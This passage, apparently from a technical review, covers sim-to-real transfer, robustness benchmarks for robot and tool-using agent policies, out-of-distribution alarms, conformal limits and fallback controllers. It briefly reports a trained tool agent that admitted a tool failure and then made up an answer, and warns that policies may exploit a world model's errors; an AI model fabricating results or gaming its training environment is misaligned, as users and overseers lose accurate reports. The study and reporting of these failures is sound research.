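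An adaptive policy avoids this compromise by estimating the current dynamics as the robot moves. In rapid motor adaptation, the policy first trains with a compact description of the simulator's true settings, such as friction and weight. The real robot can't read these settings, so a second network learns to estimate the description from the robot's recent movements and commands. The delivery robot could travel at 2 metres per second on dry pavement and 1.4 on wet if it could detect the difference from its recent movements before it had to stop.

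Giving a policy more information about the system it controls does not always improve its performance. When Ferede and colleagues added past states or past actions to their drone controller's inputs, its performance in simulation did not clearly improve. Adding the drone's true physical properties did not help either, so poor estimates of those properties cannot explain the result. The team suggests that training longer or presenting the information differently might help.

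### What the theory guarantees

The main guarantees assume that the real system matches one of the simulator's possible settings. For uniform randomization, Fickinger and colleagues tighten a bound from earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Suppose there are M candidate simulators, the task has H steps and each step earns at most 1 point. If the candidates behave differently enough to tell apart, the best policy for the randomized simulators loses at most a constant times

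M³ log(MH)

compared with the best policy for the real system. This policy can use everything it has observed during the task, so it can work out which candidate it faces. The guarantee does not cover a policy that reacts only to its latest observation, or one that training has failed to optimise.

The loss grows slowly with task length, so it matters less in long tasks. With ten candidates and the constant left out, the bound is about 9,200 points for 1,000 steps, which is useless because the task offers at most 1,000 points. For a million steps, the bound is about 16,000 points, or 1.6% of the maximum. Doubling the number of candidates makes the bound at least eight times larger.

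Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for fitted ranges, the distribution narrows to the true settings as the data grow, provided that the records rule out every other setting or mixture of settings and some technical conditions hold. If the robot has only braked gently, many different limits on its grip in an emergency stop may be consistent with its records. The fitted distribution then approaches a set of equally good explanations, which more data of the same kind cannot narrow. If no simulator setting matches reality, the method converges to the best-fitting ones, which may still be badly wrong.

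This theorem concerns the fitted distribution, not the performance of a policy trained on it. If the distribution has narrowed to a single point, it contains no variation. Training on it would suit a robot whose surroundings stay fixed, but would not prepare a robot for changes that occur after the data were collected.

### Which variations helped a robot arm

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of variation helps a vision-language-action model. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, with no real training data, and tested it on a real robot. They ran more than 10,000 real trials across five tasks, varying the background, lighting, distracting objects, target objects and target positions.

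| Varied in training | Average real success over five tasks | Stacking two bowls | Hitting a block with a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Distracting objects | 8.4% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 31.5% | 4.6% |
| Background | 15.4% | 40.4% | 2.7% |
| Camera position | 20.8% | 42.3% | 4.6% |
| Table height | 26.6% | 49.6% | 6.5% |
| All five | 37.8% | 63.1% | 11.5% |

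Varying the table height or camera position in simulation helped most, although the researchers did not deliberately change either in the real tests. This is probably because the real camera and table never match the simulated ones exactly. When the table height changes, the same object appears elsewhere in the image and requires a different movement, so the policy has to learn how an object's position in the image relates to the movement required.

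Even with all five factors varied, the robot failed in most real trials. Simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions overestimated its real performance, with an average success rate of 52.8%. For the hammer task, the success rate was 49% in simulation and 11.5% in real trials.

Redrawing the camera position or background at every step, instead of once per run, raised the average real-world success rate by about 6 percentage points. Doing the same with the lighting added less than 1 point.

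The ranking of factors may not apply to other robots. In simulated tests of a walking humanoid, *VLK* (2026) reports success rates of 41% without visual variation, 48% with varied camera settings and 87% with varied lighting. The two studies used different tasks, ranges and test conditions, so developers should measure which factors matter for their own systems.

### Reinforcement learning on many scenes and objects

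Jin and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in simulation, using a modified version of the model. Training on demonstrations alone gave an average real-world success rate of 5.6%. Adding reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised it to 33.4%, and varying the simulator raised it further to 42.8%. Reinforcement learning helped even without deliberate variation, perhaps because the policy learned from its own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely contain.

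In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains extend to scenes and objects absent from the practice. They started with π0.5, which could already pick up household objects in about 30% of simulated training tasks, and had it practise on sets of 1 to 144 tasks. The largest set required 28,800 attempts, with 20 per task in each of ten rounds.

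They compared three ways to learn from these attempts. One retrained the policy on its successes. The other two trained a critic, a model that estimates the future reward of an action. Best-of-N left the policy unchanged and used the critic to choose among 32 proposed actions. OGPO trained the policy to produce actions with high estimated reward.

Performance on unseen objects fell after practice on a single task. With practice on more tasks, the methods that used a critic outperformed the original policy by up to 58 percentage points in unseen scenes and up to 39 points on unseen objects. Retraining only on successes generalised much less well.

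The type of variety mattered as well as the amount. Training a policy with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped it handle new objects, because a new object often needs a different grip. Training with many objects, each in one scene, improved performance on both new objects and new scenes.

Some failures don't show in the averages. After practice on 144 tasks, OGPO picked up an unseen wine bottle only about 12% of the time, well below the original policy, while Best-of-N succeeded about 44% of the time. Changing the policy itself had damaged an ability it already had. All these tests were in simulation, so the gains on real robots remain unknown.

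### Software agents that call tools

The same method can train software agents, which are language models that call tools such as a search service or database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests with typing errors, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it on runtime errors absent from its training, such as timeouts.

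These errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for a model trained on clean inputs and by 23.1 points for one trained on varied inputs. The model trained on varied inputs gave up less often after an error but made slightly more wrong calls. Training on duplicate tool names did not make it better at handling them, so including a condition in training does not guarantee robustness to it. The tests covered only single-turn tasks, where an early mistake has little chance to affect later steps.

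### What variation cannot supply

Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, heat, falling battery voltage and the way materials deform on contact among the physical effects that most simulators omit. Varying another setting during training can sometimes compensate for a missing effect. Ferede and colleagues flew each drone with a full, a partly used and a nearly empty battery. On the smaller drone, the controller trained with 10% variation scored 59.9, 60.0 and 59.3, respectively. Training with different maximum propeller speeds may have prepared it for the weaker battery.

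In other cases, no available setting can reproduce the effect. If a simulator gives a joint the same friction at every speed, varying the amount will never produce friction that drops as the joint starts to move. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding disturbances to the forces at a simulated humanoid's joints. A small neural network with new random weights in each run generates the disturbances from the robot's current state, so they can take forms that the simulator's own formulas exclude. The researchers report greater robustness than with existing methods, in simulation and on TOCABI, a real 100-kilogram humanoid. However, the developer still has to limit the size of the disturbances, and the method cannot reproduce the effects of a dirty camera because it only changes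 forces at the joints.

Real data can include effects that nobody has modelled. *Physical AI* describes a study in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations improved real-world performance by an average of 38%. When real data were scarce, success rose two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless the developers also collected more real data.

Varying the training conditions also cannot cover a condition that nobody thought to include. Practice at every braking strength would not prepare the delivery robot for a child who climbs onto it, and automatic widening would not help because it changes only the settings already on the list. Xu and Tran's simulator did not model wheels slipping or breaking, so varying its parameters would not have penalised the controller for damaging a wheel. They found the problem by running the real cart.

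## Testing a decision system before release

A useful test puts the system in conditions it will meet in use but did not train on. Some of Xu and Tran's controllers never failed in noise-free simulation but failed on the real cart, and another thousand simulated runs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Before such a test, off-policy evaluation can use old records to rule out some bad decision rules, but a new rule may lead to situations those records don't cover.

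### A test procedure

Suppose the delivery robot has partly memorised the streets of the ten districts in its data. It completes 95% of trips in districts it trained on and 60% elsewhere. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the trips for testing, the test trips come from the same districts as the training trips, and the robot scores about 95%. If the developer instead trains on nine districts and tests on the tenth, the robot scores about 60%, which is the success rate to expect in new districts.

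What to hold out depends on the claim being tested. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of new objects matters, not the number of trials. For example, a thousand trials with two new objects still test the system on only two unseen objects.

A developer can organise the test in six steps:

1. Take the changes from the shift register and set a pass mark for each before seeing any results.
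2. Keep some whole conditions out of training and tuning. A condition stops being new once the developer has fixed a failure found in it, so save a few for the final test.
3. Measure success in the usual conditions, then change one factor at a time, at several strengths.
4. Combine factors, starting with those that often occur together, such as rain and darkness.
5. Introduce changes during a run as well as before it.
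6. Report the result and the number of trials for every condition, with the worst conditions beside the average.

Some of the changes a tester makes should require a different action. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass a test that only rewords them, so the tester should also ask for a different object.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Many policies now succeed at nearly all of the tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on eight of them, first in the usual conditions and then under 42 kinds of shift, including moved objects, blurred images, delayed commands and reworded instructions. The 22 static shifts began before a run, and the 20 runtime shifts began during it.

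The policies succeeded 63.8% to 98.5% of the time in the usual conditions. Their average success rates were 33.9% to 71.2% under static shifts and 35.3% to 81.8% under runtime shifts. The table gives the results for five of the policies.

| Success rate (%) | Usual conditions | Static average | Runtime average | Worst runtime shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 | 1 (object dropped on the way) |
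| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 23 (obstacle in the path) |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 16 (camera moves) |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 9 (obstacle in the path) |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 17 (camera moves) |

LingBot-VA had the best runtime average of the 17 policies but almost never recovered when the object dropped. MolmoAct2 had the best static average but never succeeded when the researchers changed the timing of its control, for example by adding a fixed delay. Fifteen of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time under that shift. The timing shift is only one of 22 static shifts, so a score of zero on it lowers the average by less than 5 points. A company that planned to run the policy on a slower computer would need to see that score separately.

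FastWAM beat π0.5 in the usual conditions but did worse on average under both kinds of shift. Most of π0.5's lead under runtime shifts came from changes to the objects and their surroundings. When the destination moved after the robot had picked up the object, π0.5 succeeded about 77% of the time and FastWAM 17%. When a camera temporarily stopped working, FastWAM did better, succeeding 90% of the time against 66% for π0.5. An average that counts each shift equally may therefore rank the two policies wrongly for a particular site.

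The same change can also have different effects depending on whether it happens before or during a run. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the destination was in a new place from the start, but 29% when it moved during the run. With camera changes, it succeeded 6% of the time when the change was there from the start and 61% when it happened during the run. The camera comparison is less direct because some of the camera movements during a run were temporary.

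### Did the policy use what it saw?

A success rate does not show whether a policy reacted to a change. To find out, the LIBERO-Pro2.0 researchers froze the camera images just before each disturbance. The freeze lasted for an eighth of the steps the policy needed for an undisturbed task. These are the results for π0.5:

| Disturbance | Live images (%) | Frozen images (%) | Frozen images, no disturbance (%) |
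|---|---|---|---|
| Object dropped on the way | 65.3 | 19.4 | 88.1 |
| Target object moves | 50.4 | 41.3 | 86.9 |
| Obstacle appears in the path | 21.1 | 41.3 | 85.6 |
| Camera moves | 16.3 | 38.8 | 85.6 |

Live images helped a great deal when the object dropped, but π0.5 did better with frozen images when an obstacle appeared or the camera moved. In those cases, the unfamiliar live images may have hurt performance more than the information missing from frozen images did.

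The researchers calculate how much live images raised the success rate under a disturbance, compared with frozen images, and subtract how much they raised it without one. The average score was negative for all five policies tested, from −4.1 to −19.8 points. The score can be negative even if a policy uses the new images, because a policy that nearly always fails under a disturbance has little success to lose when the images freeze. When the target moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. Without a disturbance, live images raised its success rate by 51.5 points, so its score for this shift was 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1.

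The team also tested responses to runtime shifts. Pausing raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four policies but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. A developer therefore has to test a planned response with the policy that will use it.

### Combined shifts

The 42 shifts form 861 possible pairs. The researchers tested ten pairs and ten groups of three on five policies. The results for π0.5 include some large losses and one puzzling improvement:

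| Shifts | Success separately (%) | Success together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fit between object and container; new object colour | 70.0 and 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Destination moves; object dropped | 76.9 and 65.3 | 22.9 |
| Changed object size; new table texture | 80.8 and 94.2 | 80.8 |
| Destination blocked; arm displaced | 19.8 and 78.3 | 73.8 |

If the shifts in the first row caused failures independently, π0.5 would succeed in about 0.70 × 0.925 = 65% of runs. It succeeded in only 12.5%, and the other four policies scored between 9% and 13%. A developer who tested only single shifts would have missed this interaction.

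The size of the loss is less certain. A policy that always succeeded at one of the eight tasks and always failed at the other seven would score 12.5%, so the combination may have made some tasks nearly impossible. The last row is also hard to explain if the combined shifts had the same strength and timing as the single ones, because displacing the arm should not make a blocked destination easier to reach. These results are a good reason to test combinations, but they can't be used to predict reliably how much a particular combination will lower the success rate.

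With ten factors at three levels each, a tester can cover every pair of levels from different factors in about 15 well-chosen combinations, instead of trying all 59,049. The tester can also use earlier results to choose each new condition. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates which condition would be most informative.

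### Whether training on the shifts helps

LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 further on 800 ordinary demonstrations and 800 with shifts of five kinds, including moved cameras and obstacles in the path. Average success under these shifts rose from 47.9% to 70.1% on the eight test tasks.

About two-thirds of the gain came from obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success with moved cameras rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The "unseen tasks" were absent only from the demonstrations with shifts. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight used for testing. The policy therefore had to handle new combinations of familiar tasks and familiar kinds of shift. This ability is useful, but the experiment does not show that the policy would withstand a new kind of shift.

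OpenVLA-OFT+ was trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark, but it did no better under static shifts than a similar version trained only on the original LIBERO tasks. The two averaged 59.2% and 59.3%, respectively.

The benchmark is simulated, and it does not vary weight, friction or stiffness. It uses only eight test tasks, and some policies' earlier training may have included them. The results are strong evidence that a policy can score high in the usual conditions and still have large weaknesses, but they do not predict success rates on a factory floor.

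### A test on real robots

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that other laboratories can copy for about $1,050. A small robot arm works inside a light box, and testers match the position of each object to a reference photograph. The researchers trained seven policies on 50 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. They then ran each policy once in each of 50 familiar scenes and 40 shifted ones, which had new colours, shapes or numbers of repetitions.

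The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 54% of the familiar scenes and 35% of the shifted ones. Only eight of the ten tasks had shifted versions, and on those eight π0.5 succeeded 22 times out of 40 in familiar scenes and 14 times out of 40 in shifted ones. Policies often coped with new colours and shapes but could not count reliably. When told to shake a pepper pot twice, for example, they kept shaking it.

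A person with no experience of the benchmark then built a copy of the setup elsewhere. Across four policies, average success on five familiar tasks was 49% on the original and 48% on the copy. On three shifted tasks, it was 55% on the original and 50% on the copy. Huang and colleagues chose tasks with high success rates for this check, so it provides little evidence about whether the harder tasks are equally repeatable.

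The light box keeps the lighting and camera position fixed so that results are comparable, which means the test cannot measure robustness to changes in either. Real and simulated tests can also measure different abilities. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes 18 real tasks on three types of robot but deliberately does not match them to its simulated tasks, so a difference between the two scores does not measure the simulator's error. Estimating that error requires running the same tasks in simulation and on real robots.

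### Tool-using agents

A software agent may face renamed tools, new error messages or impossible requests. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in a simulated system with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers and prices. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to imitate correct solutions (supervised training) and another by reinforcement learning. The test used a separate database and kinds of variation absent from training.

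The version trained by reinforcement learning coped better with changed tool names and with messages directing it to another tool. Both versions lost a lot of accuracy when the tools had to run in reverse order, and both rarely refused impossible tasks. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the supervised version ignored the error and gave an answer. The reinforcement learning version acknowledged the error and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that its training rewards were designed on the assumption that every task was solvable.

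They then added disturbed examples to the supervised training, making up 30% of the data.

| Test | Ordinary training | With disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool name with a new meaning (change in accuracy, points) | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Message directing the agent to another tool (change in accuracy, points) | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Reversed order of tools (change in accuracy, points) | −28.0 | −9.8 |
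| Impossible tasks refused | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Each kind of training example mainly improved the behavior it targeted. Training only on unexpected messages nearly eliminated failures on the second test, but the agent still refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. A test should therefore include impossible tasks, along with enough possible ones to catch an agent that refuses too often. The model is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so its failure rates may not apply to them, but the same tests would work on any agent.

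### Learned world models as test environments

A developer can also test a policy on images that a world model generates, without moving a real robot. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 381 hours of a robot clearing tables. They compared its results with real trials of seven versions of the π0.5 policy. Four versions put utensils in a bin and rubbish in a trash can, as in the world model's training data, and the other three did the reverse.

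People scored each run on whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the objects and placed them correctly. The world model was less reliable on the new, reversed task, where a developer would need it more. The correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.984 on the familiar task and 0.870 on the reversed one. A measure of ranking errors, where 0 is perfect, rose from 0.022 to 0.171.

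Even these correlations are inflated, because the three criteria differ in difficulty. Every version of the policy followed instructions more often than it placed objects correctly. A forecast that gave every version the same average real score for each criterion would have a correlation of 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the reversed one. The comparison also covers only one scene and runs of at most 20 seconds.

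World models can also show failed attempts as successes. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model sometimes showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. On its fitted trend, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would score about 18%, but one with a true rate of 90% would score 91%. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though the researchers measured this against a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

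A developer who wants to know where a policy stops working needs more than an accurate success rate. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that even the one that best matched success rates did not reliably reproduce how policies failed or the conditions in which they began to fail. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes another risk, that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. The developer should at least run the final test in a different environment from the one used for training.

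World models are useful for comparing many early versions and finding conditions to try on hardware. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) covers how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. A simple way is to correct the simulated score by the average error in matched trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated scenes. In 100 other scenes, tested both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 78 times in simulation and 60 times in reality. The corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%. If the two results disagree in 22 of the 100 matched scenes, the standard error is 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the real trials alone. The 2,000 simulated trials therefore add little precision unless the simulator reliably predicts the real result in each scene.

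### How many trials are enough

Fifteen successes in 20 trials give an observed rate of 75%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p in n trials is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 successes in 20 trials, it runs from 53% to 89%. Huang and colleagues ran each task only five times, so even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. Their averages over 40 or 50 scenes are more informative than the scores for single tasks.

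*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 real trials per condition to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points. Comparing policies can take more trials. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 356 trials per policy.

When a developer tests a policy in many conditions, the worst result may be due to chance. Suppose the policy's true success rate is 80% in each of 42 conditions, and the developer runs 20 trials in each. There is about a 75% chance that at least one condition will show a success rate of 60% or less. The developer should therefore repeat the worst conditions with new trials before concluding that they are harder.

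Suppose the developer is testing for a rare failure, and the delivery robot completes 300 trips without one. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The calculation requires independent trips from the same mix of conditions, so 300 trips along one street on one dry afternoon would not be enough. *CORE-RL* (2026) states the same assumption for its exact bounds on failure rates.

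Even a proper sample of 300 trips gives almost no information about rare conditions. A condition that occurs on one trip in 1,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in the sample. The robot could fail every time it met that condition and still pass the test. A company making 10,000 trips a day would then have about ten such failures daily.

If a condition occurs on about one trip in 1,000, a robot's developer would need about 3,000 ordinary trips for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, and about 300,000 to meet it 300 times. Creating the condition deliberately is much quicker. If the robot passes 300 varied trials in it, its failure rate there is probably below 1%, so the condition should cause fewer than about one failure per 100,000 trips. This estimate holds only if the staged trials resemble the real condition. A pavement wetted with a hose, for example, may lack the leaves and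 oil that make pavements slippery in the rain.

Developers cannot stage a condition they haven't thought of, but they can use ordinary trips to estimate an upper limit on how often such conditions occur. If 3,000 representative trips contain nothing outside the shift register, the developer can be 95% confident that unlisted conditions arise in fewer than about one trip in 1,000, provided that someone would have noticed them.

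## Noticing unfamiliar conditions in operation and falling back

A company making 10,000 deliveries a day could pass that test and still meet unlisted conditions on up to ten of those trips. Its robots then have three separate tasks: noticing that an input is unusual, judging whether the learned rule's decision is still reliable, and choosing a safe action if it isn't.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, recognising when driving must change, and choosing a safe response are separate tasks, and a robot can succeed at one and fail at another. A newly painted shopfront may look unlike anything in the training images without changing how the robot should drive. Thin ice may double the stopping distance on a pavement that looks ordinary. Even if the robot correctly detects ice halfway across a road, it still needs a safer response than stopping there.

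### Scores for unusual inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score that rises as the input becomes less like the training data. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training average while allowing for correlations. For two readings x and y, in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, its square is

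D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose pump load and temperature have a correlation of 0.9. A pump that is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 from the mean. A pump with a load 1.5 standard deviations below average and a temperature 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 6.7, although each reading is less extreme. Pumps under light loads rarely run hot, so this combination is unusual and may indicate a failing bearing.

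For images, developers usually measure distance between the features a neural network computes, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Other scores use the disagreement between several trained versions of a rule, or the rule's confidence. Confidence alone is unreliable because a rule can assign very high confidence to an input far from its training data.

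The threshold sets the balance between missed and false alarms. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily trips involve an unfamiliar condition.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar trips that set off the alarm | 95% | 70% |
| Ordinary trips that set off the alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Missed alarms per day | 0.5 | 3 |
| False alarms per day | 100 | 10 |

Even with the higher threshold, more than half of the alarms are false, because ordinary trips are so much more common. The lower threshold prevents 2.5 misses a day but adds 90 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 36 times as harmful as a false alarm.

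A developer can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary trips. The rate of missed alarms is harder to estimate because nobody has examples of the unlisted conditions. The developer can hold some known conditions out of training and estimate the rate for those, but other conditions may be easier or harder to detect.

### Drift alarms

A detector that examines one input at a time can miss a gradual change in which every input still looks normal. A drift alarm compares recent data as a whole with a reference period. One method, the cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. For example, let z(t) be the number of standard deviations by which the robots' average braking distance on day t exceeds its usual value. The company calculates

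S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 4 produces a false alarm about every 340 days. It detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 8 days on average. A threshold of 5 produces a false alarm only about every 940 days and takes about 10 days to detect the same rise. Here two days of extra delay remove almost two-thirds of the false alarms, which is a good exchange for slow brake wear but not for a fault that could injure someone tomorrow.

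An alarm that monitors only inputs can miss a conditional shift, such as one caused by poor seals. Drift alarms also detect change without identifying its cause.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a limit on its next error. Suppose the delivery robot predicts its stopping distance before it brakes. The developer keeps 99 recorded stops out of training and gives each a score equal to the actual distance minus the predicted distance. For a 90% target, the developer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.12 metres and the robot predicts a stopping distance of 0.67 metres, the upper limit is 0.79 metres, which is within the 1 metre allowed.

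The method uses the 90th smallest calibration score because the new stop and the 99 old ones make 100 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no larger than that calibration score. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The 90% chance doesn't depend on the model being accurate, though a bad model makes the limit looser.

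One miss in ten stops is too many near traffic. A target of 99.9% would need at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer, even setting the limit at the largest score would not guarantee that rate. The target is also an average over all conditions, so the robot might meet it while exceeding the limit on half of its wet stops, as long as it stays within the limit on nearly every dry one.

That average no longer holds when the mix of conditions shifts. Suppose 20 of the 99 calibration stops were on wet pavement and had the 20 largest scores. The 90th smallest score is then the 11th smallest wet score, and a new wet stop's score is at or below it only about 52% of the time. If 60% of stops in a new district are wet, coverage falls from about 90% to 71%. The new stop is no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so its score is more likely to rank high.

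Importance weighting can correct for this kind of shift. Dry stops are half as common in the new district and wet stops three times as common, so each dry case gets a weight of 0.5 and each wet case a weight of 3. The new stop also counts towards the total. If it is wet, it adds 3, and the total is 79 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 + 3 = 102.5. The limit is the smallest score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of this total, or 92.25. This is the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th, and coverage in the new district rises to about 91%.

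Weighting does not correct for conditional shift. If the calibration data contain no stops on icy pavement, the method gives no upper limit for such a stop. The developer can program the robot to fall back when there is no limit, provided the robot can detect the ice.

### Adapting the limit during use

If the developer can't estimate the weights, the robot can adjust its limit after each stop. Let α be the target miss rate and α(t) the rate that the robot currently uses to set its limit. The update is

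α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the stopping distance exceeded the limit and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α(t) = α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss moves the level to 0.055 and a hit moves it to 0.105. A lower level means a higher, more cautious limit on the predicted stopping distance. One miss lowers the level as much as nine hits raise it, so the misses settle at about one in ten.

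Adding up the updates over T stops shows why:

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 or below the limit becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, while at 1 or above every stop counts as a miss. With these settings, the average miss rate over T stops is therefore within 19/T of the target, however the conditions change. After 1,000 stops, it is within 1.9 percentage points. This guarantee requires the robot to learn the result of each prediction, which takes a second for braking but up to a year for a pump failure.

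Long-run coverage does not guarantee coverage at a particular dangerous moment. Suppose every tenth stop is at a busy road, and the robot exceeds its limit there every time but never elsewhere. Nine hits raise the level from 0.055 back to 0.10 just before each busy road. The robot has exactly the promised miss rate of 10%, but all its misses occur where they could kill someone. Keeping a separate level for busy roads would help, but the robot would still have to miss there before it adjusted.

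### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance can protect a system even when its learned rule is unreliable. A monitor checks each action the rule proposes and switches to a simple controller if the action could leave that controller too little room to keep the system safe. Engineers verify the monitor and the simple controller, which is much easier than verifying a large neural network.

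Suppose the delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback is to brake. At the lowest deceleration in the shift register, 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs up to 2 metres to stop. It could travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor lets the learned rule continue only if the nearest obstacle is at least 2.2 metres away. The robot can then stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, whatever the learned rule outputs.

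The guarantee still depends on its assumptions about the world. If ice reduces the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot that passes the check at 2.2 metres will hit the obstacle at 1.4 metres per second. A monitor that uses the same dirty camera as the learned rule may also miss the obstacle. Planning for the weakest possible braking makes the fallback safer but will interrupt many trips that the learned rule would have completed safely.

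### Learning when to stop

A stopping rule can also come from data. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a policy that imitates an expert and then faces different dynamics. The developer has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's situations in the new environment. For example, dashcam videos from another city show where a car went but not how the driver turned the wheel.

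The method, SeqRejectron, works as follows for policies that always choose the same action in a given situation:

1. Find the policies that agree with all the expert's recorded actions, and choose one to control the system.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the other policies as validators.
3. Let the chosen policy act as long as every validator would take the same action.
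4. Stop at the first disagreement.

All policies consistent with the data brake as the expert did on dry pavement, but some might brake earlier than others on snow, which is a sign of underspecification. An ordinary test for underspecification compares only a few versions of a rule, but Goel and colleagues choose validators that protect against every policy consistent with the data. These include the expert's own policy, provided it belongs to the class the method considers.

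A few validators are enough, by an argument similar to the ranking argument in conformal prediction. If we draw 20 policies at random from the same distribution and call one the challenger and the other 19 validators, then on any trip the challenger has at most a 1 in 20 chance of disagreeing with the controlling policy before any validator does. Goel and colleagues combine this bound with a result from game theory to get a way of choosing validators at random that works against every challenger, including the expert. The number of validators needed depends only on how often the developer will accept stopping too late, not on the length of the task.

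The resulting policy rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same steps. If the total cost of a trip has a fixed limit, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. Applying an earlier method separately at each step would require a number of recordings that grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of a million for 1,000 steps. Goel and colleagues also extend the method to policies that choose actions at random and to cases where no candidate policy matches the expert exactly.

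The guarantee doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, so a policy that stops immediately would satisfy the part covering that environment. The developer also needs recordings of an expert in the new conditions, so the method suits a planned move to another city better than unexpected conditions on the road. Most importantly for vehicles, the calculation ignores any harm that occurs after the policy stops.

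### When stopping is itself unsafe

Stopping can be very dangerous. If the delivery robot becomes uncertain halfway across an 8-metre road, it can reach the far side in 4 seconds at 1 metre per second. If it instead waits two minutes for an operator, it spends that time standing in traffic, so its fallback there should usually be to finish crossing slowly. If the maintenance rule for a reactor's cooling pump becomes unreliable, the safe response is to return to the engineers' old schedule rather than switch off the pump.

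Remote support can be overloaded when many vehicles ask for help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog and some cars waited in the road. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

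If workers can answer 60 requests an hour but receive 100, then after three hours 120 requests are waiting and a new one will wait two hours. A false-alarm rate that is acceptable on an ordinary day can therefore be dangerous when one event sets off alarms across a city.

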